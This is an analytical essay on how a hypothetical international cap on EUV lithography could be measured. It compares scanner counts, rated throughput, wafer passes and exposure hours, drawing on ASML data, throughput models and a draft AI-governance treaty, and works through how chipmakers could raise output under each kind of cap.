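# How to Measure a Cap on EUV Lithography: Scanner Count, Rated Throughput, Wafer Passes or Exposure Hours

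## What would a cap on EUV lithography limit, and why does the unit matter?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced processors and memory chips, including the chips that train and run AI systems. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines. If governments ever agreed to limit the production of advanced chips, these machines would be an obvious thing to cap, because nearly all leading-edge chips are made using a few hundred of them. Such a cap is hypothetical, but anyone drafting one would have to decide what to count, and the number of chips it allowed would depend heavily on that decision.

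### Printing one layer

A chip is a stack of dozens of patterned layers. Chip factories, or fabs, make many chips side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. ASML's *Strategic report*, from its annual report for 2025, describes how a fab makes a single layer. The fab deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. A lithography machine then uses light and a mask, a kind of stencil that carries the layer's pattern, to project a smaller copy of the pattern onto the resist. The fab bakes and develops the resist to fix the pattern, then uses reactive gases to etch away the material that the resist leaves bare. It may also bombard the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties before it strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer. Making a finished chip can take six months and hundreds of steps.

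Lithography sets the size of the smallest feature. The governing relation is the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ is a factor for everything else in the process. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines still print most layers of most chips. Those with the finest resolution use 193 nm light, about fourteen times the EUV wavelength. Immersion versions partly make up for the longer wavelength with a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA. For the tightest patterns, the fab still has to split one layer over several exposures with separate masks. EUV can often print the same layer in a single exposure, with fewer steps and better yield.

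Leading-edge chips therefore "need" EUV for reasons of cost and quality as much as physics. Export controls bar China's chipmakers from buying EUV machines, but they produce 7 nm chips by repeated DUV exposure. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says he thinks it possible but unlikely that the rest of the industry would return to such older processes on a large scale if EUV ran short, because modern AI chips outperform older designs by far more than the difference in raw arithmetic speed. Makers of DRAM, the working memory of computers, can choose between EUV and DUV for each layer. ASML attributes their growing use of EUV in 2025 to a lower cost per exposure. Under a cap on EUV, chipmakers could therefore still use repeated DUV exposure, which is slower and more expensive.

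### Scanners, passes, dose and nodes

An EUV machine is called a scanner because it exposes a wafer by sweeping light across it. A laser strikes falling droplets of tin, which then give off EUV light, and mirrors carry the light to the mask and on to the wafer. The mask and wafer slide in opposite directions while the light sweeps across a field of 26 by 33 mm. The machine then shifts to the next field, and repeats this dozens of times until it has covered the whole wafer, which completes one wafer pass. The wafer leaves for developing, etching and further processing, and returns for another pass when the next EUV layer is due.

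The number of passes a wafer needs depends mainly on its process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Node names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" are labels and do not measure any particular feature. By Patel's count, a 3 nm wafer has about 70 lithography layers, about 20 of which use EUV. He estimates that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity built with Nvidia's Rubin processors needs roughly 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, which takes 1.1 million EUV passes. The 5 nm chips and the memory bring the total to about 2 million. These are round numbers given in conversation, but they show the scale of AI computing's demand for wafer passes, which an EUV cap would limit.

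Dose is the light energy that reaches each unit of wafer area, in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). Each combination of resist and pattern requires a certain dose, and a scanner delivers light at limited power, so a higher dose means a longer exposure. Loading and aligning the wafer take the same time whatever the dose. The same scanner can therefore expose considerably fewer wafers an hour with one resist and pattern than with another, so a rated throughput means little without its test conditions, such as a dose of 30 mJ/cm².

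ASML sells two families of EUV scanners. Low-NA scanners have a numerical aperture of 0.33 and do nearly all the production work today. High-NA scanners, at 0.55, can print features about 40% smaller if the process factor k₁ stays the same, and ASML expects them to start supporting high-volume manufacturing in 2027. Among the low-NA models, ASML rates the NXE:3600D at 160 wafers per hour and its successor, the NXE:3800E, at 220. (The report that gives the 220 figure also includes an interview in which the chief executive says 230.) The newest High-NA model, the EXE:5200B, reaches 175 wafers per hour.

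### How many machines there are, and how many are coming

ASML describes itself as the world's only manufacturer of EUV systems. Reuters (2026) reports the same and names TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron among the customers rushing to add capacity. The best figure at hand for the installed base is Patel's estimate of "something like 250 to 300" machines industry-wide in early 2026, for which he gave no method. The estimate is good enough for judging proportions, but a treaty would need an exact inventory.

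Production is on firmer ground, since the manufacturer publishes its plans. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for low-NA scanners at around 65 in 2026 and said that it planned to add 30% for 2027. For 2028 it was "investigating" another 30%; Reuters, covering the same announcement, reported both increases as intentions. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) translates these percentages into machines:

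| Year | Low-NA EUV scanners | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | Shipped |
| 2026 | about 65 | Expected output |
| 2027 | about 85 | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | Under investigation in July 2026 |

By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was saying that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% (RTTNews, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026). The plans already exceed Patel's forecast from earlier in the year that ASML would make 80 machines in 2027 and only a little over 100 by the end of the decade.

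If ASML builds everything in the table and nobody retires a machine, the number of scanners will grow from 250–300 in early 2026 to roughly 510–560 by the end of 2028, not counting High-NA systems. A cap would have to limit this growth. The growth would also be hard to reverse, since ASML says that about 95% of all the lithography systems it has sold in the past 30 years, DUV included, are still in use.

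### What people have proposed

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

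Under Article VI of their draft, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of fabs and key inputs, following new AI chips from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. AI chip production would stop where monitoring proved infeasible. The notes to the article list EUV machines among the inputs worth monitoring. Sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, but every transfer of the equipment that makes them would need consensus in an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The rules differ because an AI chip stays useful for a few years, whereas a production line keeps making chips for many. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up its chip industry and then withdraw.

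Paragraph 7 comes closest to a cap. It would allow the Executive Council to limit the total annual production of finished AI chips to a level that permits replacement of ageing chips and modest expansion but prevents stockpiling. Article VI sets no quantitative limit on EUV lithography and names no unit for one.

One reason to cap scanners instead of chips is that, as Scher and colleagues admit in the draft's definitions, no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. (The notes to Article VI, however, identify large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication as features that distinguish today's AI chips.) A cap on EUV would not depend on that line, but it would also limit chips for phones and laptops, because the same scanners print them. A chipmaker under the cap could still make more AI chips by making fewer of the others. Patel describes such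 a shift of capacity in recent years, though he believes that little remains to be shifted.

A second proposal would restrict who may buy the scanners. In an opinion piece in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten argue that ASML should sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely and under democratic control. Their main target is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (van Gerven, 2026), an editorial in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, calls their concerns justified but argues that only international agreements can meaningfully constrain AI. While demand exceeds supply, the restriction is also very unlikely to limit output, because a scanner that ASML is barred from selling to Terafab would go to another customer and print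 just as many wafers there. The proposal needs no unit of measurement because it sets no limit on the total.

### Four units and two fabs

Neither proposal, then, names a unit for an EUV cap. Four candidates suggest themselves:

- **Scanner count:** the cap limits how many EUV scanners a company or country may have.
- **Rated throughput:** the cap limits the sum of the wafers per hour that the maker specifies for those scanners.
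- **Wafer passes:** the cap limits how many times in a year the scanners expose a whole wafer.
- **Exposure hours:** the cap limits the hours in a year that the scanners spend exposing wafers.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Fab A and Fab B each own ten EUV scanners. Fab A's are NXE:3600Ds, rated at 160 wafers per hour, and Fab B's are NXE:3800Es, rated at 220. Each scanner exposes wafers for 5,000 of the year's 8,760 hours in Fab A and for 7,000 in Fab B. Fab A's process takes 20 EUV passes per wafer, while Fab B's takes 15 because Fab B prints some layers with DUV.

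| Measure | Fab A | Fab B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Rated throughput (wafers per hour) | 1,600 | 2,200 | 1.4 |
| Exposure hours per year | 50,000 | 70,000 | 1.4 |
| Wafer passes per year | 8.0 million | 15.4 million | 1.9 |
| Finished wafers per year | 400,000 | about 1,030,000 | 2.6 |

The table assumes that every scanner runs at its full rating while exposing wafers, and that the rest of each fab can keep up. Real scanners are much slower (Patel uses a figure of about 75 wafers per hour), but the ratios hold as long as both fabs fall short by the same fraction. The two fabs have the same number of scanners, but Fab B produces more than two and a half times as many wafers. A count of wafer passes would show only part of this difference.

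### Three tests for a unit

A cap binds if it stops an increase in output that would otherwise have happened, so whether it binds depends on what the industry would have done anyway. A ceiling of 100 new low-NA scanners for 2027 would stop nothing, because ASML plans capacity for about 85. A ceiling of 40 would stop many deliveries, but output could still rise if fabs got more out of the machines they had. ASML already sells upgrades for scanners in the field, and Fouquet says that its productivity upgrades provide "significant wafer capacity". The test is therefore the cap's effect on wafers and chips, even when the cap is written in machines.

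A verifier must be able to confirm the capped figure, because parties to an agreement of this kind would not trust one another's word. Scanner count looks promising on this criterion. As Patel describes, ASML assembles each scanner in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many planeloads and spends months reassembling it. This process leaves evidence outside the fab. Wafer passes and exposure hours are documented mainly in the fab's own records, so a verifier would need access to those records or an independent way of measuring.

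A chipmaker games a cap when it reports everything truthfully and stays under the limit but still makes more chips. Hiding a scanner or falsifying a log is cheating, and catching it is a matter of verification. The way to game a cap depends on its unit. Under a cap on scanners or exposure hours, Fab A would benefit from replacing its machines with Fab B's faster model. Under a cap on wafer passes, it would gain more from adopting Fab B's process, which needs 15 passes per finished wafer instead of 20.

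## How does a number of scanners become a number of exposed wafers?

Fab A and Fab B ran every scanner at its full rating, which real fabs do not manage. A realistic calculation needs a term for each way in which a scanner falls short:

passes per year = scanners × rated throughput × achieved fraction × availability × utilization × 8,760 hours

The achieved fraction is the rate at which a scanner exposes wafers while it is working, divided by its rated throughput. Availability is the share of all hours in which the scanner can run, and utilization is the share of those available hours in which it exposes production wafers. The last term is the number of hours in a year.

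The equation holds by definition, so any increase in passes must come from one of the first five terms. A cap on scanner count limits only the first term, and a cap on rated throughput limits the product of the first two. Exposure hours are scanners × availability × utilization × 8,760, so a cap on hours does not limit the rating or the achieved fraction. A cap on wafer passes limits the whole product.

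### Hours: availability and utilization

Chipmakers and their suppliers already share a set of terms for classifying a machine's hours. SEMI, the industry association for chip manufacturing, first published its E10 standard in 1986. The standard divides all of a machine's time into six states that don't overlap. The invented hours below add up to one year for one scanner.

| E10 state | What the scanner is doing | Hours |
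|---|---|---|
| Productive | Exposing production wafers | 6,000 |
| Standby | Fit to run, but waiting | 700 |
| Engineering | Fit to run, but in use for experiments | 700 |
| Scheduled downtime | Undergoing planned maintenance | 500 |
| Unscheduled downtime | Broken down | 300 |
| Non-scheduled | Outside the work schedule, for example during installation or a shutdown | 560 |

Even with agreed states, "availability" has more than one meaning. Robinson, in *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?*, an article for the fab-software supplier INFICON, sets out four formulas, each consistent with E10. They differ on whether engineering time counts as available and on whether non-scheduled time belongs in the total. For the scanner above they give these results:

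| Time counted as available | Divided by all hours | Divided by all hours except non-scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| Productive, standby and engineering | 84.5% | 90.2% |
| Productive and standby only | 76.5% | 81.7% |

According to Robinson, maintenance teams prefer the 90.2% figure because they do not want to answer for hours in which managers chose to switch a machine off, while finance departments prefer the 84.5% figure because they want to see all the hours they paid for. The identity needs the 84.5% figure because it multiplies by all 8,760 hours. Utilization is then 6,000 out of 7,400 available hours, or 81%. If a fab declared 90.2% instead, the formula would give about 6,410 productive hours when the scanner had only 6,000.

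An EUV scanner loses available hours mainly to its light source. Hosler's *Laser-produced plasma source productivity*, a forecast for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries from around 2016, lists the routine jobs: replacing the generator that makes the tin droplets, swapping the mirror that collects the light, and emptying the tin catch. The drive laser can also fail. Hosler assumed 73% availability for the scanner together with its track, the attached machine that coats and develops the resist. Current machines do better. ASML's High-NA fleet, which is still maturing, reached 84% in July 2026, and ASML is targeting 90% for the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer term (van Gerven 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*).

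High-NA scanners also show that availability is a poor guide to output. ASML counted more than 400,000 wafers on these machines by the end of 2025, and van Gerven reports more than 1.35 million exposures by mid-July. If both figures count passes and all ten running systems worked throughout that period, each averaged about 490 wafers a day. At 84% availability and 135 wafers per hour, the rate the newest model reached in acceptance testing, a machine could expose about 2,700 a day. Customers do not yet use these scanners for high-volume manufacturing, so low use is the most likely reason for the bulk of the difference.

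Utilization falls when a scanner waits for wafers, a mask or its track, and when engineers take it over for experiments. It also rises and falls with demand. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* lists "higher levels of lithography tool use for certain customers" among the reasons ASML's service and upgrade sales grew in 2025. Dassen gives no percentage, but his remark confirms that some chipmakers had spare scanner capacity and used part of it.

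### Seconds: the time per wafer

The achieved fraction depends on how long each wafer spends in the machine. A simple model is:

time per wafer = fixed overhead + number of fields × scan time per field

The overhead covers loading, aligning and moving the wafer. The scan time depends on dose and source power. A full field of 26 by 33 mm has an area of 8.58 cm², so at a dose of 30 mJ/cm² it must receive about 0.26 joules of EUV light. Doubling the dose doubles the scan time, because the wafer has to move half as fast under the light. Doubling the source power halves the scan time. Once the stages that carry the wafer and mask reach their top speed, a lower dose or a brighter source no longer shortens the scan.

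Some invented but plausible timings show how much this matters. Suppose a scanner has an overhead of 10 seconds per wafer and scans a field in 0.13 seconds at 30 mJ/cm². (*EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) gives an exposure time of around 0.1 seconds per field for a scanner with a 250 W source.) With 96 fields, a wafer takes 22.5 seconds, which matches the NXE:3600D's rating of 160 wafers per hour. Suppose also that the stages cannot scan a field in less than 0.09 seconds.

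| Dose (mJ/cm²) | Fields per wafer | Seconds per wafer | Wafers per hour | Achieved fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 96 | 18.6 | 193 | 1.21 |
| 30 | 96 | 22.5 | 160 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 127 | 26.5 | 136 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 127 | 37.5 | 96 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 127 | 43.0 | 84 | 0.52 |

The figure of 127 fields comes from Hosler, who compared ASML's standard test wafer with a mix of real products. Some of those products used only 18 mm of the field's 26 mm width, so a wafer needed more fields. Narrowing a field doesn't shorten its scan, because the scan runs along the 33 mm side. Hosler also assumed that products would need a dose of 40 mJ/cm², twice the 20 mJ/cm² then used for the test wafer.

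Doses have kept rising since. According to *ASML Dilemma* (Patel, Koch and Graphein, 2023), the required dose grows exponentially as features shrink, and ASML has not increased source power fast enough to keep up, so the scanner has to slow down. If this is right, the achieved fraction will tend to fall with each new node, because the rating still assumes 30 mJ/cm². A chipmaker can raise the fraction with a more sensitive resist or a layout that fills the field better.

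The light also weakens with use. In Hosler's example, the collector mirror loses about 0.27% of its reflectivity a day, and output falls from 1,622 wafers on the first day to 1,604 on the fifth. If the mirror is changed six times a year, as he assumes, each one would lose about 15% of its reflectivity before being replaced.

New models shorten both the scan and the rest of the time each wafer takes. ASML attributes the NXE:3800E's speed to a new wafer handler and faster stages as well as a stronger source (*TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*). More power on its own brings diminishing returns, since it shortens only the scan. According to Parameter (2026), summarising a Reuters report, ASML expects a 67% increase in power, from 600 to 1,000 watts, to raise throughput by about 50%, from 220 to about 330 wafers per hour, by the end of the decade.

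### Patel's three and a half scanners

In a March 2026 interview, Patel used a shortened form of the identity to estimate how many scanners AI computing needs. He estimated that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes roughly 2 million EUV passes, with 1.1 million for 3 nm logic and the rest for 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. He did not divide the rest between 5 nm logic and DRAM, but if a 5 nm wafer takes 10 to 20 passes, each DRAM wafer must take between 4.5 and 5.

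He then assumes that a scanner exposes about 75 wafers per hour and is up 90% of the time:

75 × 0.90 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 passes per scanner per year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 scanners

Patel rounds this to three and a half. At the NXE:3800E's rating of 220 wafers per hour, the same calculation gives 1.73 million passes per scanner and about 1.15 scanners per gigawatt. Patel expects about 700 EUV scanners by the end of the decade and divides by 3.5 to get 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if AI took every wafer. Dividing by 1.15 would give about 600. He says he left out improvements in throughput per machine for simplicity.

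He did not say where the 75 came from. His formula has no term for utilization, so the figure has to cover both slow exposure and the hours when a functioning scanner is idle.

Older machines explain part of the gap between 75 and 220. By the end of March 2023, ASML had shipped 190 scanners of the three previous models, according to Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML conference slides. Their ratings ranged from 112 to 160 wafers per hour. Those 190 would make up about two-thirds of the 250–300 scanners that Patel counts today. If they average 135 wafers per hour and all the rest run at 220, the fleet's average rating is about 160. (Upgrades in the field will have raised some of the older ratings.)

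Dose, field layout and idle time can account for the rest. In the table of timings, a dose of 50 mJ/cm² and 127 fields reduce throughput from 160 wafers per hour to 96. If the scanner exposes production wafers for 85% of its available hours, it averages 82 per available hour, not far above Patel's 75. Patel's figure is believable for an average machine, though the arithmetic does not prove that these are the causes.

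Other estimates of average output also fall far below the ratings. *ASML’s EUV Tools Have A Throughput Problem, But Lyncean Has The Answer* (2021), from Patel's own firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated that ten scanners could make about 15,000 wafers a month on TSMC's 3 nm process, with each wafer needing 20–25 EUV exposures. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) interpolated between ASML's published cumulative counts of exposed wafers, divided by the number of scanners shipped, and found an average of 904 wafers per scanner per day for late 2022.

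| Estimate | What it describes | Wafers per scanner per day | Average per hour, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 3 nm production, 2021 | 990–1,230 | 41–51 |
| Chen | All scanners shipped, late 2022 | 904 | 38 |
| Patel | Typical scanner, early 2026 | 1,620 | 68 |
| Maas and colleagues | Best single day, first reached in February 2022 | over 3,000 | over 125 |

Chen's average probably understates the output of working machines. He divided by every scanner ASML had shipped, including those that customers had not yet put into production, and the fleet was growing fast. If new machines took half a year to start work, the divisor would be about 143 instead of 172, and the average would rise to nearly 1,090 wafers a day, which is still only about 45 an hour.

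The last row shows that the ratings are within reach. Maas and colleagues report that one NXE:3600D at a customer's site exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day, and that by June 2022 a machine had averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week. Exposing 3,000 wafers in a day means averaging 125 an hour, or 78% of the rating, including all interruptions. However, this is a record for a single machine, and the slides don't give the dose. According to the same slides, 51 scanners each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022, up from 15 in 2021 and one in 2020. That requires an average of only 1,370 wafers a day.

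Totals like these give only the product of several factors, so they cannot show why the average is so low. Chen considers idle time, maintenance, very high doses and wafers for research and development as possible causes. He concludes that the scanners either ran at 120 wafers per hour or more and stood idle more than 60% of the time, or ran far more slowly. Patel's figure is ambiguous in the same way. A scanner rated at 160 wafers per hour averages 75 per available hour if it runs at 47% of its rating and never waits, or if it runs at 80% and works for 59% of its available hours.

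A cap on machines would affect these two cases very differently. In the first, the chipmaker would have no idle time to recover, so it would need a more sensitive resist, a stronger source or a better layout to raise output. In the second, it could raise output by more than 60% just by keeping its scanners busy for 95% of their available hours. To tell the cases apart, an analyst would need the dose and field count for each layer and the scanner's hours in each E10 state. Neither Patel's estimate nor ASML's totals include these figures.

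### The reference fleet

Since the true values are unknown, a comparison of caps has to start from assumed ones. The reference fleet is an imaginary group of 100 scanners with these characteristics:

| Term | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rated throughput | 160 wafers per hour | The NXE:3600D's rating, and near the rough fleet average above |
| Achieved fraction | 0.60 | Matches a dose of 50 mJ/cm² and 127 fields in the simple model |
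| Availability | 0.90 | Patel's figure, and ASML's near-term target for High-NA |
| Utilization | 0.85 | Allows for some waiting and engineering work |

Its yearly output is:

100 × 160 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 8,760 ≈ 64.3 million passes

Each scanner performs about 643,000 passes a year, 9% more than Patel estimated. At his figure of 2 million passes per gigawatt, the fleet could supply about 32 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year if it made nothing else. All these inputs are plausible round numbers chosen for illustration and do not describe any particular company's fab.

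The owner could raise output while keeping the number of scanners at 100 by replacing every machine with one rated at 220 wafers per hour, raising utilization from 0.85 to 0.95, or raising the achieved fraction from 0.60 to 0.70.

| Change | Multiplier | Passes per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 64.3 million |
| Replacement by 220-wafer machines | 1.375 | 88.5 million |
| Utilization of 0.95 | 1.118 | 71.9 million |
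| Achieved fraction of 0.70 | 1.167 | 75.1 million |
| All three | 1.79 | 115.3 million |

The changes differ in difficulty. Replacing scanners takes money and a place in ASML's order book. Raising utilization to 0.95, above the 0.90 that Hosler assumed, would cut each scanner's time for waiting and experiments from 1,183 hours a year to 394. Raising the achieved fraction to 0.70 would require cutting the dose from 50 to about 40 mJ/cm² in the simple model, if nothing else changed. Availability stays at 0.90 throughout because it can't rise much. Even 0.93, ASML's long-term goal for High-NA, would add only about 3% to output.

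Multiplying the three changes together treats them as independent, which is a simplification. Doubling only the source power of the scanner in the simple model would raise its rating from 160 to about 193 wafers per hour, a factor of 1.21, because the stages would reach their top speed on the test wafer. On wafers that need 50 mJ/cm² and 127 fields, throughput would rise more, from 96 to about 152 wafers per hour, a factor of 1.58, because these wafers spend more of their time under the light and their higher dose would keep the stages below top speed. Faster wafer handling would instead help the low-dose test wafer most. The gain from a new machine can therefore be larger or smaller than the ratio of its rating to the old machine's, depending on what its maker improved and what the fab prints.

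## How much could output grow if only the number of scanners were capped?

If an agreement capped the reference fleet at 100 scanners and regulated nothing else, the fleet's owner could still raise output by the 79% already calculated through faster machines, higher utilization and a higher achieved fraction. Output could grow even further, because ASML already sells a machine rated above 220 wafers per hour and is developing faster ones.

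### What counts as one scanner

A cap on scanners has to define what counts as one scanner, which is hard because an EUV scanner is a set of modules that ASML can replace separately. Serial numbers are easy to check, but a machine could keep its number while ASML replaced nearly everything else. Counting frames has the same weakness. If the cap counted light sources, fabs would still have good reason to hold spare parts because the sources need frequent repair, and inspectors would have to decide how many spare parts amount to another source.

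The projection optics, the mirrors that form the image on the wafer, are a better candidate for the part that defines a scanner. They come from one supplier, the German company Zeiss, and a scanner cannot expose anything without them. They are not on Hosler's list of parts that fabs routinely replace. The cap would then count each set of EUV projection optics as one scanner, from the day the set leaves the manufacturer until inspectors see it destroyed. A chipmaker with a damaged set could get a new one only by surrendering the old one.

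The rule also has to cover machines that are not printing chips for sale. Each exemption would open a way around the cap:

| Machine | What an exemption would allow | Safer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Research scanner at a chipmaker | Buying it for research and later printing products on it | Count it |
| Idle scanner | Keeping a reserve and switching it on when demand rises | Count it |
| Scanner in storage or transit | Stockpiling machines before a withdrawal from the agreement | Count it from shipment |
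| Dismantled scanner | Reassembling it, or using its parts to build up another | Count it until its optics are gone |
| Prototype at ASML | Running customers' wafers at the manufacturer's site | List it separately and ban production |

A dismantled scanner deserves particular suspicion, because ASML takes every scanner apart to ship it. A scanner in crates may be scrap or a few months from production. Parts also move between machines. ASML reports that in 2025 it reused 90% of the parts returned from the field and its factories, across its whole business and not only EUV.

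Negotiators would be most tempted to exempt research scanners, since a ban on new ones would slow work unrelated to production volume. High-NA scanners illustrate the risk that exempt machines could later be used for production. In July 2025, van Gerven counted five research machines of the first High-NA model: two at Intel, one each at TSMC and Samsung, and one in a laboratory that ASML shares with the research institute imec (*ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*, 2025). A year later, ASML's managers told analysts that Intel was using High-NA lithography to make some of its Core Ultra processors, but did not say which machines it used (Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). If the owner of the reference fleet had five exempt research scanners with the same characteristics and moved them into production, output would rise by 5%.

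### Replacing old machines with faster ones

Each new low-NA model has been considerably faster than the last. The table applies each model's rated throughput to the reference fleet, first with everything else unchanged, then with utilization raised to 0.95 and the achieved fraction to 0.70, as before.

| Scanner | Rated wafers per hour | Passes per year, other terms unchanged | Passes per year, all three changes |
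|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400C | 135 | 54.3 million | 70.8 million |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 64.3 million | 83.9 million |
| NXE:3800E, as first delivered | 195 | 78.4 million | 102.2 million |
| NXE:3800E, after its throughput upgrade | 220 | 88.5 million | 115.3 million |
| NXE:3800E, 2026 version | 230 | 92.5 million | 120.6 million |
| NXE:3800F | 260 | 104.5 million | 136.3 million |
| Future scanner with a 1,000 W source | 330 | 132.7 million | 173.0 million |

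The first four ratings are for a dose of 30 mJ/cm², and the calculation assumes the same dose for the other three. ASML rated the NXE:3400C at 170 wafers per hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm².

The 230 and 260 figures come from ASML's (2026) first-quarter results video, in which the company said it had raised the NXE:3800E from 220 wafers per hour to 230 and the specification of the NXE:3800F from 250 to 260. Tom's Hardware reports that the NXE:3800F will be introduced in early 2027. It will take longer to affect the world's fleet, since Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, expects the "lion's share" of 2027 shipments to be NXE:3800Es, and Fouquet, the chief executive, speaks of it contributing to capacity around 2028.

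The 1,000 W source has run only in research tests. heise online's *EUV Lithography* gives 2030 for a production-ready version, while in April Fouquet said 2031. ASML told heise online that it sees a clear path to 1,500 W and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000 W. Throughput would rise proportionally less than power.

ASML's Dassen told analysts that shipping 30% more scanners in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments did, because the shipments would no longer include the slower NXE:3600D. The average new scanner would therefore be about 12% faster than in 2026 (1.45 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.12). If a cap held 2027 deliveries to the 2026 number, the capacity delivered would still grow by about 12%.

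The number of wafers a faster model adds depends on the fab. Tom's Hardware calculates that the step from 230 to 260 wafers per hour gives 21,600 extra exposures per scanner per month, assuming the scanner runs at its full rating around the clock. With the reference fleet's achieved fraction, availability and utilization, the gain would be about 9,900.

### Upgrading a machine in place

A chipmaker can also upgrade the scanners it already owns to make them faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*, the first NXE:3800E could expose more than 195 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm², and a later upgrade would raise that to 220, a gain of 13%. If upgrades raised the reference fleet's ratings by the same proportion, output would grow from 64.3 million to about 72.6 million passes a year.

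An older model, the NXE:3400B, also became faster after its introduction. Van Es put its initial throughput at 125 wafers per hour, and *Inside EUV* gave up to 145 in early 2019. In mid-2019, WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reported a maximum of around 155 at customers' sites. These figures may be for different doses, so the true improvement could be smaller than the apparent 24%.

Upgrading a scanner in place does not turn it into the next model. Van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* reports that ASML originally developed the NXE:3800E's faster stages for High-NA machines. A 3600D fitted with a better source would still have its old stages. The 1,000 W source may face a similar limit. ASML told heise online that the rest of the scanner must also change, in particular to withstand the higher power and move the mask faster, and it could not confirm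 that existing machines could take the upgrade. Until it does, the 330 figure should count as a gain from replacing scanners rather than upgrading them.

ASML says its upgrades cover every version of its low-NA scanners, and demand for them has been strong. Sales of services and field upgrades rose 26.2% in 2025, to €8.2 billion. Quarterly sales rose from €2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2025) to €3.29 billion a year later, about €400 million above the company's forecast. Tom's Hardware attributes the excess largely to demand for productivity upgrades. These totals include ordinary maintenance, which grows with the installed base, and they do not show how many wafers the upgrades added.

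Part of the 2025 figure is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the upgrade work probably brought new machines up to the specification their buyers had ordered. Dassen wrote that ASML carried out a "significant number" of field upgrades on the NXE:3800E that year, and that these shifted a substantial part of EUV system revenue into the service and upgrade category. Anyone drafting a cap would have to decide whether completing a promised machine counts as improving it.

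The demand for upgrades in 2026 is easier to interpret, because chipmakers are short of cleanroom space (the filtered-air halls that house the machines) and an upgrade adds capacity without taking up more of it. In its second-quarter results video, ASML (2026) described a growing share of the upgrades as "software led", which means they take little machine time and raise productivity immediately. Fouquet says customers have asked ASML to speed up the development of further upgrades, which it plans for 2027 and 2028. A cap on scanner count would also limit how many machines chipmakers could add, but deliberately and permanently.

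### How chipmakers would respond

Chipmakers could use both upgrades and new machines. Fouquet said in July that customers want as much of both as they can get. The newest machines go to 2 nm production and later to 1.4 nm, while the upgrades mostly serve earlier generations.

Under a cap, however, each new machine would have to replace an old one, which makes extra capacity expensive. A chipmaker that replaces a scanner rated at 160 wafers per hour with one rated at 230 gains only 70. Unless it can sell the old machine, it pays more than three times as much for each additional wafer per hour as it would if it could keep both. At the price of around $180 million that Tom's Hardware gave for an early NXE:3800E, replacing the reference fleet would cost $18 billion. The swaps would also interrupt production. If each took six months, the new scanner would need about 14 months of work to make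 up for the lost passes.

Chipmakers would probably pay. ASML's order book for 2027 was nearly full by July, and the company says it can charge more for its scanners because the present shortage makes them worth more to customers. Customers have also replaced whole models in the field before. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* describes them replacing NXE:3400Bs with NXE:3400Cs during 2019, when only 38 machines were in the field.

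Under a global cap, replacing a scanner with a faster one raises the count unless the old one is destroyed. If each country has its own cap, the owner can instead sell the old scanner to a buyer in a country below its cap, where it can keep printing wafers.

If the rule counted serial numbers or frames, ASML could keep the shell of a 3600D and install new stages, a new source and a new wafer handler, and the rebuilt machine would still count as the same scanner. It is unclear whether a 3600D frame could accept the parts of a 3800E, but a cap would make every permitted frame valuable, so ASML would have a strong commercial reason to design parts that fit. Counting projection optics would stop anyone from turning one scanner into two, but it would not prevent a rebuild if the old optics could stay in the machine.

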